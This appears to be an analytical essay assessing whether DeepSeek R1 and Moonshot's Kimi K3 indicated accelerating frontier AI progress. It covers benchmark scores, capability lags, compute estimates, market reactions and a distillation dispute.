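The market took several days to react. Between the market close on 24 January and that on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the main index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Companies were reporting earnings at the time, so Taboga doesn't attribute the whole fall to DeepSeek. The larger fall in chip shares is consistent with investors fearing that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed.

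That fear was about demand for compute, not about how fast the best models were improving. It also turned out to be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper models led people to use far more AI. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026.

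Other observers concluded that DeepSeek had caught up and would soon be ahead. Mowshowitz attributes much of this impression to timing. DeepSeek had just released its best model while several American companies were about to release theirs, and within two weeks it was clear that the Americans still led. DeepSeek had also released R1 as soon as it was usable, leaving known faults to fix in a later version, which made the company look further along than it was.

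### Was R1 evidence of acceleration?

R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, extended to January 2025, reaches about 134.7. R1 was therefore about 5 points above the old trend, which is ten months of progress at the old pace. It also seems to have needed far less compute than o1. For a reader who knew nothing about OpenAI's models, this would have been close to the second finding in the table.

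But o1 had scored 142.7 five weeks earlier, 3 points above R1, so anyone who knew that already had better evidence of a speed-up than R1 could provide. R1 could still help show whether the jump depended on something only OpenAI knew. Another company had reproduced most of the gain quickly and cheaply, which makes a lasting change slightly more likely. If we assume the chance of such a reproduction was 0.5 with a lasting change and 0.4 without one, the probability of a lasting change would rise from 50% to 56%.

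People who said in January 2025 that AI had sped up were therefore right, but mainly because of o1. DeepSeek did not take the lead, as some people had expected it to. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model on their own composite of tests, and DeepSeek did not close that gap until May. They also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

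DeepSeek seems to have fallen further behind after R1. R1 came out only five weeks after o1, though the lag is never below four months in Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models since 2023. By April 2026, US government testers placed DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in tests of narrow cybersecurity skills, where V4-Pro fell between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from that November (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Mowshowitz thinks DeepSeek had been about eight months behind all along and had matched only some of the leaders' abilities sooner. On either account, DeepSeek did not go on to overtake the leaders after R1.

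### Kimi K3 and the claim that America had lost its lead

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Axios wrote the next day that America's commanding lead was gone. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

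Other reactions to Kimi K3 were more cautious. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks and demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Moonshot had scaled up well-known methods, whereas DeepSeek had been unusually quick to switch to a new kind of model with R1. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought K3 was roughly where he would have expected it on the existing curve.

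Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the difference. According to a count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the announcement's 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The choice of tests helped K3, since two-thirds of them covered vision or agents and none covered cybersecurity, biology or advanced mathematics.

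The scores below come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, which the company published with the weights and which added some harder tests.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Long programming projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
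| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Two of K3's best results against Fable 5 are weaker than they look. On SWE-Marathon, Anthropic's safety filters interrupted Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks and passed the work to a fallback model. Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. On Terminal-Bench, the announcement listed Fable 5's score as 84.6, but the model card raised it to 88.0, which turned a clear win for K3 into a tie.

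### What independent testers found

K3's best independent result was in building web pages. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 1,679 in Arena's blind comparisons, against 1,631 for Fable 5. If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, people preferred K3's page about 57% of the time. That is a real lead in one popular skill, but it can't support a headline about a whole country's AI.

The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, found a much larger gap in cybersecurity, this time with K3 behind. They asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The leading models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still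 did better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before, which reached step 11.

K3 may be unusually weak at cybersecurity. Mowshowitz relays a suggestion that Moonshot trained it partly on Fable 5's outputs, which would have included few good cybersecurity examples because Fable 5 refuses such requests. But safety filters don't explain why K3 also did poorly on the hardest mathematics.

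K3 was nearly as good as the leader at office work, but it was slow and expensive. On realistic business projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated its analysis about equal to Fable 5's but its presentation weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Each project took K3 almost an hour and cost $10.57. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost less with K3 ($2,437) than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($3,443) or Fable 5 ($5,631), but far more than with Grok 4.5 ($640). Taboga concludes that K3 was close to the frontier in both capability and price, and offered nothing like R1's saving.

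### How far behind was K3?

K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculates a lag of about a month and a half. On the ECI, the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, based on an unofficial score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2). Before any mathematics results were available, scaling01 had predicted an ECI of 158.3 from the Artificial Analysis score alone. The tests that Artificial Analysis then used, more than half of them agent or short coding tasks, evidently overstated K3's ability.

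The ECI estimate is the better guide to general capability, and it puts K3 below the frontier under any interpretation. Fable 5 scored about 160 at the time, and the line that Epoch AI later drew through the frontier's reasoning models was at about 163 on the day of K3's release. Moonshot's own models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, almost the same as OpenAI's 14.3, so Moonshot was improving at about the frontier's pace but not catching up.

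Lambert and Mowshowitz gave similar estimates within days, of three to five months and four to six months respectively. Everyday use supported these estimates. In August, Cloutier and colleagues scored K3 above Fable 5 on their composite of coding, research and office tasks but still preferred Fable 5 for their own work.

The S&P 500 fell 1.5% after R1's release and again around K3's, although a war and a general fall in chip shares were also affecting prices the second time. Nvidia fell less after K3, by 4.6%, and the heaviest losers were Moonshot's Chinese rivals Zhipu AI, down 35%, and MiniMax, down 17%. Investors seem to have learned that Moonshot was a stronger competitor, which has little to do with how fast the best models were improving.

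### What Moonshot needed to build it

A week before K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 fell just short of the frontier, so the prediction narrowly held, though The Decoder presents it as the first claim K3 disproved. It is harder to judge whether K3 was exceptionally efficient, because neither the announcement nor the model card gives its training compute.

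Pretraining takes about six FLOP for each parameter in use and each token of text, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed number, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be almost five times Epoch AI's figure for R1 and 4% of its figure for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning would add to K3's total, possibly by a lot.

Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over the year-old Kimi K2, which is slightly below the usual estimate of threefold a year. Even if the leading developers had none of Moonshot's methods, a gain of that size wouldn't suggest that algorithms were improving faster than before.

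*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling's summary of Moonshot's report, shows where the methods came from. The main novelty is that three-quarters of the model's attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size, whereas a standard model looks back at every earlier word. Doubling the length of a document then doubles the work in those layers instead of quadrupling it. Other parts build on designs that DeepSeek had published. For reinforcement learning, Moonshot created 51.2 million small virtual machines in which models could attempt tasks. It trained nine specialised teacher models of its own and combined them into one model.

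How much of K3's ability came from American models remains in dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of making about 3.4 million queries to Claude through fraudulent accounts, mostly about coding, tool use and working as an agent. Those are K3's strongest skills, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that most of K3's ability came from imitation. A model trained only to imitate another has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes. If it departs from the other model's behaviour at 1% of steps, it will do so at least once in 63% of hundred-step tasks. K3's good results on long programming projects therefore suggest that Moonshot's own reinforcement learning mattered a lot.

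Size also explains part of the gain. Mowshowitz thinks that K3 is about what one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and that Moonshot won't be able to take another step that large for a while. The company's compute was already stretched, and within days of the launch it had to stop accepting new subscribers.

K3 therefore matches the first finding in the table, a newcomer about five months behind. Its compute is unknown, its score was below the frontier line, and its claimed efficiency gain was ordinary. Someone undecided about acceleration before 16 July had reason to raise their probability of it to about 55%, or by less if they already expected Chinese models to keep to their trend.

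### Which findings would count

The clearest evidence of acceleration would be a newcomer's score too high to reach by catching up with existing models. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's line for frontier reasoning models stands at about 168.5 on the ECI. Scores are uncertain by 2 or 3 points, so a newcomer would need about 173 to be clearly above it. The case would be much stronger if outsiders had confirmed a low compute figure and if tests with private questions gave similar results. Later models would also have to stay above the line, since one very large training run can produce a jump that doesn't repeat.

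A newcomer's method could be evidence of acceleration even if its own model isn't. Developers would have to show that the method saves more compute as training runs get larger, or that it adds to other improvements that are arriving faster than before. The leaders would also have to lack an equivalent. A newcomer that took the lead and then kept improving faster than the old leaders had would be good evidence too, because it would no longer have a leader to copy.

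Much of what makes headlines has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about as likely if frontier progress is steady as if it is accelerating. This includes a short lag behind the frontier, first place on one popular benchmark, a low price, a very large parameter count and a fall in share prices. The same goes for a short time between a company's founding and its first strong model, because each new company starts with more published research and better models to learn from than the last one had.

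People most often misread cost by comparing one developer's final training run with another's whole budget. They also mistake the price of using a model for the cost of building it, although a company can choose to sell cheaply. They usually misjudge capability by rating a newcomer on its release day, when it looks its best, and then assuming that its recent rise will continue until it overtakes the leaders. DeepSeek's record after R1 shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

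A disappointing newcomer doesn't prove that the frontier is advancing steadily either. Under the numbers assumed above, a newcomer's failure to come within five months of the frontier should lower belief in acceleration only from 50% to 44%. Leading developers can also speed up before they release the models that would show it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an ECI of about 161, since 24 February 2026. K3 came out almost five months later and scored lower, and comparing released models would not have shown how long Anthropic had been ahead.
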